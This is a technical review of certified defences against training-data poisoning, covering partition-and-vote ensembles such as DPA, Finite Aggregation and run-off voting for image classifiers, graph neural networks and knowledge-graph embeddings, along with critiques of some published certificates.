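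Modifying, inserting and deleting training images affect a random sample differently, so the number of changes that can be certified depends on the kind of change. If the winner has 70% of the vote and the runner-up 20%, Jia and colleagues' formulas certify the prediction against 172 modified images, 243 inserted ones or 414 deleted ones. They also proved that their certificate is tight, meaning that no method could certify a larger number from the same vote shares without assumptions about how the base models learn.

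Those shares are averages over every possible sample, and there are far too many to train on them all. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and used the votes to calculate a lower limit for the winner's share and an upper limit for the runner-up's, at a chosen level of confidence. The resulting certificate is probabilistic, so it has a small chance of being wrong even if the defender does everything correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that this chance accumulates as a service answers new queries.

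With 1,000 models and s = 100, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 changes of any kind, including modifications. DPA with 1,200 partitions reached 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions. DPA counts each modified image as two changes, so its certified accuracy against 100 modifications was lower, at 86.5%. On this dataset, bagging is ahead if the attacker edits items, and DPA is slightly ahead if the attacker only adds them. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that DPA certified over 46% of test images against 10 poisoned items, while random-subset methods certified under 40% with an error rate of 0.1%. They acknowledge that the random-subset figures cover a somewhat broader range of attacks.

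The two designs expose base models to poisoning at similar rates. Levine and Feizi considered 200 flipped labels among 60,000, with 50 labels per model. Random sampling without replacement would expose 15.4% of models to a flipped label, and disjoint partitions would expose at most 16.7%. Fixed partitions therefore remove the estimation error while exposing, at most, slightly more models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) made a similar change to bagging in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replacing random sampling with a hash that controls how many models each item can reach. They also computed how many predictions a single attack can change at once.

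### Structured overlap

DPA's proof treats every change as removing two votes from the winner's lead, which is realistic because the attacker can choose partitions whose models vote for the winner. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation reduces the advantage of this choice by training a group of models on each item, since the votes within a group are usually mixed.

The defender picks a second number d and hashes the items into k × d small buckets. The defender then copies each bucket into d of k × d training sets, following a fixed pattern, and trains one model on each set. Each training set consists of d buckets, so on average it is as large as a DPA partition. Each item is used to train d of the k × d models, which is the same fraction as in DPA, 1/k.

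Suppose d models use a given bucket, and a of them vote for the winner and b for the rival. At worst, a change in that bucket makes all d models vote for the rival. The winner's lead then shrinks by two votes for each model that had voted for the winner, by none for each that had voted for the rival, and by one for each of the rest, which totals 2a + (d − a − b) = d + a − b. To certify r changes, the defender adds up the r largest of these totals over all buckets and checks that the sum is at most the winner's lead, or at most the lead minus one if the rival wins ties.

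With k = 50 and d = 16, the earlier vote has 800 models, split 224, 480 and 96. After allowing for the tie-break, the lead is 480 − 224 − 1 = 255. If some buckets reached 16 models that all voted for class 1, a change to one of those buckets could remove 32 votes of lead, and the certificate would cover seven changes, as in DPA. If the worst buckets each reach 15 models that vote for class 1 and one that votes for class 0, a change removes at most 30 votes of lead, so eight changes remove at most 240 and the certificate covers eight.

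On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, counting the overlap in this way enlarged the certificate for 37.9% of test images, by an average of 1.18 changes. With d = 5, it enlarged the certificate for only 1.5% of them, presumably because an attacker can easily find five models that all vote for the winner. The largest gains in certified accuracy over DPA were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, and all three required d = 32, which takes about 32 times as much training. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

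### A second round of voting

In the 14–30–6 vote, the six models that chose class 2 don't affect the margin between classes 0 and 1. But a classifier normally scores every class, so these models' scores also contain information about which of the two leading classes is more likely. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this information in a second round between the top two classes, in which each model votes for the one it scores higher.

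If five of the six models score class 1 above class 0, class 1 wins the second round 35 to 15, and its margin is ⌊(35 − 16)/2⌋ = 9 instead of 7. The certificate must also cover attacks that change which classes reach the second round. To eliminate class 1 in the first round, the attacker would have to move both other classes ahead of it, which would take at least 14 changes. The attacker could instead get class 2 into the second round by moving five votes to it from class 0, but class 2 would then have to beat class 1. If the 14 models that chose class 0 split evenly between the other two classes, class 1 would lead that round 37 to 13, and overturning that lead would take 13 changes. The easiest attack therefore needs ten changes, so the certificate covers nine.

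A run-off can also shrink a certificate. If all six models scored class 0 above class 1, the second round would end 30 to 20 and the margin would fall from 7 to 4. Across whole test sets, the gains outweigh the losses at larger budgets. Adding a run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The run-off needs no extra training. For CIFAR-10 with k = 250, the base models took about 3 hours to train on one graphics processor for DPA with a run-off, and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

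At an anonymous reviewer's suggestion, Rezaei and colleagues also trained d models with different random seeds on each DPA partition, averaged their scores, and counted the result as one vote. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, using their figures and those of Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
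| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Averaged DPA with run-off, d = 16 | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Averaged DPA with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The last row produces the paper's headline gain of 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation. The run-off explains little of this gain, since adding one to averaged DPA improved CIFAR-10 results by at most 3.70 points. The rest must come from better base models, but the size of the jump is puzzling. Going from 16 to 32 averaged models added 20 points at a budget of 20 changes, while the same step on GTSRB, also with k = 50, added less than half a point. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

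### Items that depend on one another

Gosch and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that DPA's guarantee holds however the training items depend on each other, as long as an item's partition does not depend on any other item that the attacker could change. The guarantee can therefore cover edges that share a node or triples about the same person, as well as images, which are usually treated as independent examples.

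Their theorem divides the dataset D into a trusted part, which every base model may use, and a set of items that the attacker may change. The hash can use the trusted part and the item itself, but nothing else. The defender also chooses a distance d(D, D̃) that counts the changes between the clean data D and the poisoned data D̃. Finally, d_h is the largest number of partitions that one unit of change can touch. The vote cannot change as long as

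d_h · d(D, D̃) ≤ ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋.

The proof is the same as for DPA, except that r changes now alter up to d_h · r models instead of r. For graph labels, the node features are trusted and determine each label's partition, so flipping a label affects one partition and d_h = 1. For edges, Gosch and colleagues hash the features of the two endpoints regardless of their order, so adding or deleting an edge also affects one partition.

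The condition fails if the attacker can change edges and the graph is split into tightly connected communities, which would otherwise give each base model a coherent piece to learn from. One new edge might redraw the communities and move many other edges. d_h could then be as large as k, and the certificate would cover no changes.

The theorem also shows that copying items into several partitions reduces the number of changes a given margin covers. If each item goes into three partitions, d_h is 3 and a margin of 7 covers only two changes. Copying can still strengthen the certificate if it improves the base models enough to widen the margin. For the 800 models in the Finite Aggregation example, the theorem gives a margin of 127 and, with d_h = 16, a certificate for seven changes. Finite Aggregation's own theorem gives eight because it accounts for how the models in each bucket vote.

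The unit used to measure the attacker's budget also affects d_h. If the attacker controls one data supplier whose items lie in every partition, one unit of change can affect all k partitions. Assigning each supplier's data to a single partition reduces d_h to 1, but limits the number of useful partitions to the number of suppliers. Even when d_h = 1, a valid certificate may have little value, and on sparse graphs the base models quickly run short of labels and edges.

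### How far any defence can go

The refinements of DPA gain a few changes or a few percentage points, so the basic approach may already be near a limit. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture such a limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, they propose, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned items in a training set of N, where the constant does not depend on N or n.

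The formal version concerns one test input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner gives the most likely label with at least a fixed probability τ. The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on any number N of examples, an attacker who knows the true data distribution can reduce the probability of that label to the level of random guessing or below by inserting and deleting, on average, at most order N/n examples. The conjecture covers only learners that use their training data, which excludes, for example, a program that always gives the same answer.

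Suppose a task is pure memorisation, with 1,000 possible inputs whose labels are unrelated, and 60,000 training examples are drawn at random. A learner can't label an input it has never seen, so it needs on the order of 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen any particular one. Each input appears about 60 times in the training set, so an attacker can erase all the information the data contain about one input by altering about 60 examples, or 0.1% of the training set. The fraction an attacker must poison is inversely proportional to the number of examples a learner needs.

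Wang and colleagues proved that this relationship holds for memorisation and for two other tasks. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match each group to its label. In the other, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the learner has to work out which cloud's centre is nearest to a given input.

If the conjecture is true, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor. A defender can set k = N/n, so that each base model has the n examples it needs. If the correct class then leads the runner-up by a fraction m of the votes, DPA tolerates about (m/2) · N/n changes, which scales as N/n, like the conjectured limit. The conjecture does not rule out a defence that tolerates five times as many changes as DPA, which would be very valuable in practice.

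Defenders may benefit from looking for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this mainly by changing the data augmentation, that is, how images are altered to make extra training examples. On CIFAR-10, the new base models matched the old ones' accuracy with half as much data. The number of partitions, k, could therefore double, and DPA could certify roughly twice as many changes at similar accuracy. On GTSRB, the number of certified changes more than tripled. These gains are much larger than those from overlap or a run-off, although the new models were also trained for longer and with other changes to the settings.

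Defences based on nearest neighbours had certified robustness to more changes than DPA where low clean accuracy was acceptable. This advantage came from the learner rather than from the way of defending it, though it had seemed to count against DPA's optimality. The nearest-neighbour defences compared images using hand-designed features that do not depend on the training data, and DPA became about as robust when Wang and colleagues gave it base models built on the same features.

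No full proof or refutation of the general conjecture appears to have been published by December 2026. The conjecture assumes that clean training examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Edges and triples generally are not, so even a full proof would not directly give a limit for graph data.

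## Applying the split to graph neural networks

A voting ensemble limits an attack only if each edit alters few base models. This is hard to ensure on a graph, because a graph neural network passes each node's features along its edges, so one edited node can affect all its neighbours. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways of dividing a graph, together called PGNNCert, and derived limits on how many base models each kind of edit can alter.

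### Dividing a graph by edges or by nodes

In edge-centred division, the defender joins the identifiers of two linked nodes and hashes the result to assign the edge to one of S subgraphs. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes, their features and the training labels. The defender trains one GNN on each subgraph, and each GNN casts one vote on a node's class using only the edges in its own subgraph.

Adding or deleting one edge changes one subgraph and therefore one base model. An injected node appears in all S subgraphs but has no edges in most of them. In those subgraphs it sends no messages, and because it has no label, it doesn't affect training. It can affect only the base models whose subgraphs contain at least one of its edges, so an injected node with ten edges can alter at most ten base models. Li and colleagues count the affected models the same way when the attacker deletes a node or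 changes its features.

This is a weak guarantee against, for example, a fake account that follows hundreds of others. Node-centred division reduces the count to one. Li and Wang had already used both divisions against evasion in *AGNNCert*, and they explain why simpler ideas fail. If each node appeared in only one subgraph, it would receive only one vote. If every subgraph kept all the nodes, but only the edges that touch nodes assigned to it, neighbours assigned to other subgraphs would still send features into it. Li and Wang therefore replace each link with two one-way edges, and put all of a node's outgoing edges in the subgraph given by hashing that node's identifier.

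Suppose paper A is linked to papers B and C, and the hash assigns A to subgraph 7 and B to subgraph 12. The edges A→B and A→C go into subgraph 7, and B→A goes into subgraph 12. If an attacker rewrites A's features, B and C receive different messages in subgraph 7. In subgraph 12, A receives messages but sends none, so no other node's vector changes. This holds however many links A has.

The disadvantage is that each link now lies in two subgraphs. Deleting the link between A and B removes an edge from subgraph 7 and another from subgraph 12. If both papers have training labels, both base models learn from changed vectors, so one deleted edge counts as two altered models. In AGNNCert, where the attack comes after training, the same deletion changes one vote on A and one vote on B, so no prediction loses more than one vote.

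PGNNCert can also classify whole graphs, such as molecules. The defender then removes from each subgraph the nodes assigned to other subgraphs, along with those nodes' edges. One changed edge again alters at most one model.

| Change | Edge-centred | Node-centred, classifying nodes | Node-centred, classifying graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge added or deleted | 1 model | 2 models | 1 model |
| One node with m links injected or deleted | m models | 1 model | 1 model |
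| Features of one node with m links rewritten | m models | 1 model | 1 model |

With S = 50, the largest possible margin is 25. At that margin, edge-centred division tolerates at most 25 changed edges or two injected nodes with ten links each, while node-centred division tolerates at most 12 changed edges or 25 such nodes. Li and colleagues say node-centred division tolerates up to 25 edges and nodes in total, but by their theorem each edge uses up two of the 25.

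Both divisions also require permanent node identifiers, since renumbering the nodes after a deletion would move many edges to other subgraphs. Gosch and colleagues instead hash node features, which avoids this problem but works only if the attacker cannot change the features.

### Accuracy and certificates

Li and colleagues used 50 subgraphs to classify nodes and 60 to classify graphs. The table gives clean accuracy with GCNs as the base models.

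| Dataset | Content | Ordinary GCN | Edge-centred | Node-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Citations | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CiteSeer | Citations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| PubMed | Citations | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Amazon-C | Products bought together | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AIDS | Molecules | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG | Molecules | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PROTEINS | Proteins | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
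| DD | Proteins | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Most of the losses are small, but on AIDS the edge-centred ensemble makes about twelve times as many errors as the ordinary GCN. The average AIDS graph has only 16 edges, so most of its 60 subgraphs are empty.

For graph classification, Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with bagging on random samples of the training graphs. The columns give certified accuracy when the attacker changes 0, 5, 10 or 15 edges.

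| Dataset | Method | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS | Edge-centred | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS | Node-centred | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD | Bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD | Edge-centred | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD | Node-centred | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

PGNNCert's certificates are clearly stronger here, but those from bagging cover a broader attack. A bagging certificate limits how many training graphs an attacker can change, but allows any change to those graphs, including their labels. PGNNCert limits the number of individual edges changed and gives no guarantee against flipped labels, because every base model trains on all the labels.

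The comparison also omits the simple baseline of always predicting the more common class. PROTEINS and DD each have two classes, so this baseline is right about half the time or more, and no edge attack can affect it. PGNNCert's certified accuracy is near 50% at five perturbed edges and well below that at ten, so its guarantee is useful only against attacks on a handful of edges.

### Too few labels and too few edges

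Graph datasets, unlike image datasets, often have too few examples to share among many base models, as Gosch and colleagues show in their 2026 paper. Their version of Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 843 training labels. When they split the labels among 80 partitions, leaving about ten per base model, the ensemble's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% for a GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 partitions, accuracy was just over 20%. With more than 100, some partitions would have no labels.

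The main difficulty is that a partition's ten labels may not cover all seven Cora-ML classes, and a model is unlikely to learn a class it has never seen. If the classes were equally common, ten random labels would cover between five and six of them on average. Gosch and colleagues also use half of each partition's data to choose the best point in training, which leaves about five labels to learn from. Five labels would cover fewer than four classes on average.

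Splitting edges instead can leave most nodes without neighbours within a partition. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so with 50 partitions each base model gets about 160, which connect at most 320 of the 2,810 nodes. A GCN without edges is equivalent to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features. With more than about 30 edge partitions, the ensemble was less accurate than an MLP.

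Gosch and colleagues used an MLP as their structure-free baseline and compared its clean accuracy with that of a GCN and APPNP on four citation graphs with 30% of the nodes labelled. APPNP is a GNN that classifies each node from its own features and then averages the results over the surrounding graph.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
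| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

On CiteSeer, the MLP beats the GCN even without an attack. A certified GCN with the same clean accuracy as the ordinary GCN would therefore be vacuous against edge changes at every budget. On the other three graphs, a certified GCN can lose between 5 and 11 percentage points of accuracy before the MLP becomes the better choice.

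The accuracy gap between an MLP and a GCN depends heavily on the experimental setup. In *MUSE* (2023), an MLP reached 56.1% on Cora and 56.9% on CiteSeer, against 81.5% and 70.3% for a GCN. The gap was probably this large because the models had far fewer labels, and an MLP cannot spread label information along edges. Scarce labels make an edge certificate more worthwhile, because the MLP alternative is so inaccurate, but they also make it harder to split the labels among many models.

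### Whether PGNNCert's guarantees are vacuous

Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's published code on its original data splits with 60 subgraphs. They report that the node-centred version scored below the MLP on every dataset they compared, and therefore call its structure certificates vacuous. They also argue that its guarantee against altered features applies only to classifying whole graphs, because in node classification every node is in every partition. Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by December 2026, but readers can check both criticisms against their figures and proofs.

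The published figures for Cora-ML and CiteSeer support the criticism that the guarantees are vacuous. PGNNCert's clean accuracy with GCNs was 68% and 67%, while the MLP in the 2026 study reached 74.0% and 70.4%. The two teams prepared the graphs somewhat differently, however. Certified accuracy is lower still. On Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs, Li and colleagues report 58.8% at a perturbation size of 25, which corresponds to 12 edges under node-centred division.

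PubMed is an apparent exception, with PGNNCert at 83% to 85% and the MLP at 73.1%, but the gap may reflect a weak baseline, since that MLP has only eight hidden units. An average PubMed paper has between four and five links, so under edge-centred division it has an edge in at most about five of the 50 subgraphs, and at least 45 of the 50 votes use only the paper's own features. If an ensemble like this reaches 83%, a well-trained MLP on the same data should come close. The rerun on identical splits is a fairer test than comparing figures from two papers, and it went against PGNNCert.

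The same arithmetic helps to explain why PGNNCert loses so little accuracy when it divides a citation graph, since most of its votes hardly use the edges. It may also explain why, in one test on Cora-ML, PGNNCert's accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1% after Metattack, an established poisoning attack on graph structure, made 40 changes to the graph.

Amazon-C is much denser. A product with the average of 71.5 links would have an edge in most of the 50 subgraphs, so the votes depend on the graph, and the ensemble matched the ordinary GCN's 81% accuracy. Sparsity is therefore no reason to expect vacuous certificates there. Comparing the ensemble with a well-trained MLP on the same split would show whether the certificates are useful.

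The criticism of the feature guarantee is partly right. Li and colleagues prove that an altered node cannot affect other nodes in a subgraph where it sends no messages. This is enough if the altered node has no label and is not the one being classified, and if training uses no quantity computed over all the nodes, such as their average features. But a labelled node is a training example in every subgraph.

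Suppose an attacker rewrites the features of a labelled paper with three links. Under the theorems, this alters three models with edge-centred division and one with node-centred division, but all 50 models train on the false features. Li and colleagues assume that injected and deleted nodes have no labels, but they do not rule out feature changes to labelled nodes, so their theorems are too strong. Rewriting the features of the paper being classified also changes the input to all 50 models. The problem does not arise when PGNNCert classifies whole graphs, because each subgraph then omits the nodes that play no part in it.

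Restricting the guarantee to unlabelled nodes makes it valid but also strengthens the objection that it is vacuous. An MLP trains only on labelled nodes and classifies each node from that node's own features. It is therefore immune to every change that PGNNCert's node-classification proof covers: changed edges, injected or deleted unlabelled nodes, and altered features on unlabelled nodes other than the one being classified. For node classification, PGNNCert is worth using only where its certified accuracy exceeds the MLP's clean accuracy. This holds even for injected nodes, where PGNNCert outperforms earlier certificates based on random noise.

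### Adding labels and edges inside each partition

Gosch and colleagues try to solve the sparsity problem with Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), which adds predicted labels and edges to each partition. The predictions may depend only on the partition's own records and on data that the attacker cannot change. A model trained on all the labels would make better predictions, but one flipped label could then affect every partition.

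A flipped label can still cause many wrong predicted labels in its own partition. This does not weaken the certificate, because the voting theorem already covers the case where every altered model switches its vote to the strongest competing label.

A defence against label flipping splits only the labels and gives every base model all the edges and features. Each partition then goes through three steps.

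1. Label propagation spreads the partition's few labels along the edges. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive predicted labels.
2. A GNN trains on the real and predicted labels. Its 50 most confident predictions in each class become further labels.
3. A new GNN trains on the enlarged set and casts the partition's vote.

Label propagation repeats a simple update until the scores settle:

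F ← αÃF + (1 − α)Y.

The matrix F holds the current scores, with one row per node and one column per class. Y has the same shape, with a 1 for each real label and 0 elsewhere. Ã weights links as a GCN does, but without adding one to each node's number of neighbours. Gosch and colleagues set α to 0.9, so at each update a node takes most of its score from its neighbours and the rest from the real labels.

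For example, suppose four papers form a chain, A–B–C–D, where A is labelled biology and D is labelled physics. The scores for B settle at about 0.25 for biology and 0.19 for physics, and those for C are the reverse. The scores therefore favour biology for B and physics for C, although no model has learned from their text.

With seven classes, the two rounds can add as many as 700 predicted labels to the original ten or so. On Cora-ML, adding 50 to 200 labels per class in each round worked well. Adding ten or fewer gave the next GNN too little to learn from, and adding 600 or more brought in too many errors. Propagation works best as the first step because it needs no training, whereas a GNN trained on ten labels makes poor predictions.

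To defend against changed edges, the method splits only the edges and gives every base model all the features and labels. Within each base model, a GNN trains on one partition and predicts each node's class with a confidence score. The method then links pairs of nodes predicted to be in the same class, starting with the pairs whose combined confidence is highest. If three papers are predicted to be physics papers with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the method links the first two before linking either to the third. A second GNN trains on the graph with the added links and casts the vote. Gosch and colleagues sort the nodes by confidence to find the best pairs without scoring every possible pair.

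If an attacker can change both labels and edges, the method splits both and repeats a cycle of adding edges, propagating labels and self-training. Each altered record still affects one base model, so the certificate adds label and edge changes together.

### Results against label, edge and joint poisoning

The table gives the k/2 ceiling on the certificate for the main experiments, with the amount of real data left in each partition.

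| Attack | Graph | k | Real data per partition | Highest possible budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Cora-ML | 80 | 11 labels | 40 flips (4.7% of labels) |
| Flipped labels | PubMed | 500 | 12 labels | 250 flips (4.2% of labels) |
| Changed edges | Cora-ML | 800 | 10 edges | 400 changes (5.0% of edges) |
| Changed edges | PubMed | 800 | 55 edges | 400 changes (0.9% of edges) |
| Both | PubMed | 250 | 24 labels and 177 edges | 125 changes in total |

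ST-GPA usually restored clean accuracy to 70–80%, and its certified accuracy fell more slowly as the budget grew. In a comparison of three types of GNN, clean accuracy was about 80% with split labels, 76% with split edges and 67% with both. Clean accuracy rose from about 20% to over 70% with NodeFormer, a more recent transformer-based design, on Cora-ML with 40 label partitions.

On a two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of test nodes against flips of 5% of the labels and 36.2% against flips of 10%. An exact method for very wide networks did about the same. The test used only a few dozen labels, so 5% is one or two flips, and the 66.5% figure has a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

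The label results are the most convincing part of the study, because the MLP has no automatic guarantee against flipped labels. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) found that an MLP was the least robust of the models they certified against this attack, and that denser graphs and more links between nodes of the same class made GNNs more robust. The graph therefore helps protect against bad labels, as long as the attacker cannot change it. The label method also works on much larger graphs, including ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, where adding edges would take too much computation.

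The edge results are harder to interpret. With 800 partitions, a base model on Cora-ML starts with about ten of the 7,981 real edges. ST-GPA may then add up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph contained, or about 160,000, an average of 114 neighbours per paper. The GNN used to select these edges relies almost entirely on features and labels, as does the final GNN.

A defender could run the same procedure with no real edges. The resulting model would be immune to any edge attack and would need no partitions or vote. It would lack only the ten real edges that each base model has, so it should be about as accurate as a single base model. This would be a stricter baseline than the plain MLP that Gosch and colleagues use, which has no self-training step. ST-GPA's clean accuracy of about 76% is only a few points above the best MLP result of 74.0%, and the extra training may account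 for much of that difference.

Gosch and colleagues report that adding partitions keeps improving the edge certificate, and describe the possible improvement as theoretically unlimited. This fits the same explanation, because if accuracy hardly depends on the real edges, the defender can split them among any number of models and lose little accuracy. The certificate is still valid, but it may be protecting information that the ensemble barely uses.

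The certificates are nearly useless against joint attacks on small graphs. Splitting both labels and edges leaves so little data in each partition that Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten partitions. The certificates can therefore cover at most five changes, even when the vote is unanimous, and in practice the ensembles had almost no certified accuracy against a single poisoned label or edge. ST-GPA did raise their clean accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points. A few hundred partitions are possible on PubMed, which has about seven times as many labels as Cora-ML.

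### Graphs whose links join different classes

ST-GPA assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. It uses label propagation, which gives a node its neighbours' labels, and adds edges between nodes that appear to be in the same class. Gosch and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial graphs of 774 nodes. ST-GPA began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and gave strong results when more than 70% did.

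Standard citation graphs pass this test, but many other graphs do not. Kohn, Hoffmann and Scherp (2024), in *Edge-Splitting MLP*, report the following shares.

| Graph | What a link means | Edges within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | Citation | 81% |
| PubMed | Citation | 80% |
| CiteSeer | Citation | 74% |
| Minesweeper | Neighbouring cells in the game | 68% |
| Amazon-ratings | Products bought together | 38% |
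| Actor | Names on the same Wikipedia page | 22% |
| Roman-empire | Related words in an article | 5% |

The raw share of links within classes can mislead when one class is much larger than the others. Minesweeper is within the range where ST-GPA began to help, but most of its cells contain no mine, so even random links would often join two safe cells. Kohn and colleagues' score, which adjusts for this, is 0.01 for Minesweeper, where 0 means no more links within classes than chance would produce. Cora's adjusted score is 0.77. The threshold also comes from graphs that appear to have two equally large classes, where random links would give a share of about 50%. For a graph with seven classes, the threshold may be quite different.

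Plain label propagation can perform very poorly when links mostly join different classes. *Simplifying Node Classification on Heterophilous Graphs with Compatible Label Propagation* (2022) reports that it reached 15.6% accuracy on Texas, a graph of web pages in which 6% of links join pages of the same class. A GCN reached 54.2% and an MLP 67.9%. If planted links are a concern in a graph like this, the MLP is the better choice because it is more accurate than the GCN and immune to the attack.

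The difficult cases are graphs whose links are informative but usually join different classes. On Chameleon, where 23% of links are within a class, LINK, a model that uses only the links, reached 58.3% accuracy in the same study, while an MLP reached 35.9%. Ignoring the links would lose much of that accuracy, and ST-GPA would add mainly the wrong kind of link.

One possible repair is to estimate which classes tend to link to which, and to propagate labels accordingly. The 2022 study did this and reached 69.6% on Texas and 43.3% on Chameleon. The estimate comes from labels, features and links, so a defender could compute it separately inside each partition without breaking the proof. It is an open question whether a few labels or edges would be enough for a reliable estimate. Gosch and colleagues leave methods for such graphs to future work.

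## Applying the split to knowledge-graph triples

A knowledge graph is harder to split than a citation graph for two reasons. An embedding model usually has no node features, so it learns about an entity only from that entity's triples. It also has to rank thousands of entities rather than choose between a few classes. Researchers have trained ensembles of embedding models on parts of a knowledge graph since at least 2019, but they aimed to cope with random errors, and their methods give no guarantee against an attacker.

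### Ensembles built for accuracy

*Adaptive knowledge subgraph ensemble for robust and trustworthy knowledge graph completion* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2019) presents AKSE, an ensemble for graphs that software extracts from web text. Each base model trains on a subgraph with 70% of the triples, selected by a random walk that moves between triples with the same head or the same tail and sometimes jumps to a random triple. AKSE trains 10 to 100 base models, then averages their vectors for each entity and relation to form a single model. For each relation, a base model gets more weight if its predictions on the triples it did not train on are close to the ensemble's.

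Averaging the base models' vectors makes queries as fast as with one model. It works only if the base models place entities in roughly the same positions, for example because they start from the same random vectors. Reversing the sign of every vector in a TransE model leaves all its scores unchanged, but averaging the original and reversed models makes every vector zero.

Wan and colleagues tested AKSE by replacing the head or tail of up to 30% of the training triples with a random one. The table shows Hits@10 without noise and with 30% noise.

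| Model | FB15k-237, clean | FB15k-237, 30% noise | WN18RR, clean | WN18RR, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 42.3% | 22.4% | 49.8% | 23.8% |
| AKSE with TransE | 46.9% | 39.9% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| DistMult | 39.4% | 23.4% | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| AKSE with DistMult | 42.1% | 38.4% | 48.8% | 39.5% |
| ConvE | 49.1% | 34.4% | 51.0% | 18.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from simple averaging. With equal weights, the TransE ensemble still reached 37.6% and 39.5% under noise. Wan and colleagues also tested a graph extracted from the web, in which roughly a fifth of the facts are wrong. AKSE raised accuracy at classifying triples as true or false from 73.7% to 87.3% for TransE, but only from 81.2% to 81.5% for DistMult.

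The paper attributes part of this robustness to each base model training on less noise. A smaller subgraph contains fewer false triples, but in roughly the same proportion, so the more likely explanation is that averaging cancels out random errors. An attacker's triples can all bias the models in the same direction, in which case averaging does not cancel their effect.

AKSE's design also rules out a certificate based on counting unaffected models. Each triple appears in about 70% of the subgraphs, so one planted triple can alter about 35 of 50 base models. It can also alter models whose subgraphs do not contain it, because it changes the number of next steps the random walk can choose from. The same random numbers can then send the walk along a different route and select different genuine triples.

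Averaging is also a problem because one altered model can outweigh all the others. Suppose nine of ten models score Paris 0.2 above London, and a poisoned model scores London 5 above Paris. The average then favours London by 0.32, although Paris would win a vote nine to one. Capping the size of scores or vectors would limit this effect, but AKSE's weights also depend on the whole ensemble's predictions, so an altered model can change the weights of all the others.

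Other ensembles of embedding models expose even more of their members to each triple. *Parameter Averaging in Link Prediction* (Sapkota, Demir and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that average the scores of different kinds of model, combine several models with short vectors, or save copies of one model at different points in training. The paper's own method keeps a running average of one model's parameters and updates it only when accuracy on validation data improves. These methods generally train every member on the same graph, so a planted triple can reach all of them.

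### A certificate for random subgraphs

One published theorem does claim to certify embedding models against poisoned triples. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis mainly about language models, trains 100 embedding models on random subgraphs. Each subgraph keeps each triple with probability p, and each model votes for its ten highest-scoring answers. If the winning answer appears on a share p_A of the lists, the theorem certifies it against

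⌊log(p_A/(1 − p_A)) / (2·|log(1 − p)|)⌋

changed triples, whatever the attacker does. For p_A = 0.92 and p = 0.7, the formula gives one triple.

This cannot be right in general. One planted triple enters about 70% of the subgraphs. Suppose every model trained on that triple drops the right answer from its list and adds a particular wrong one. The right answer then keeps only the votes from models trained without the triple, about 0.3 × 0.92 or 28% of the total, while the wrong answer has at least 70%. The theorem sets no conditions on how the models learn, so it would have to hold for models this sensitive. Real models can be almost this sensitive, as the single-deletion attacks on WN18RR showed.

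The formula also ignores the runner-up. Each model votes for ten answers, so the runner-up can have 91% when the winner has 92%. Changing a few lists would then reverse their order, but the formula would still give a certificate of one triple.

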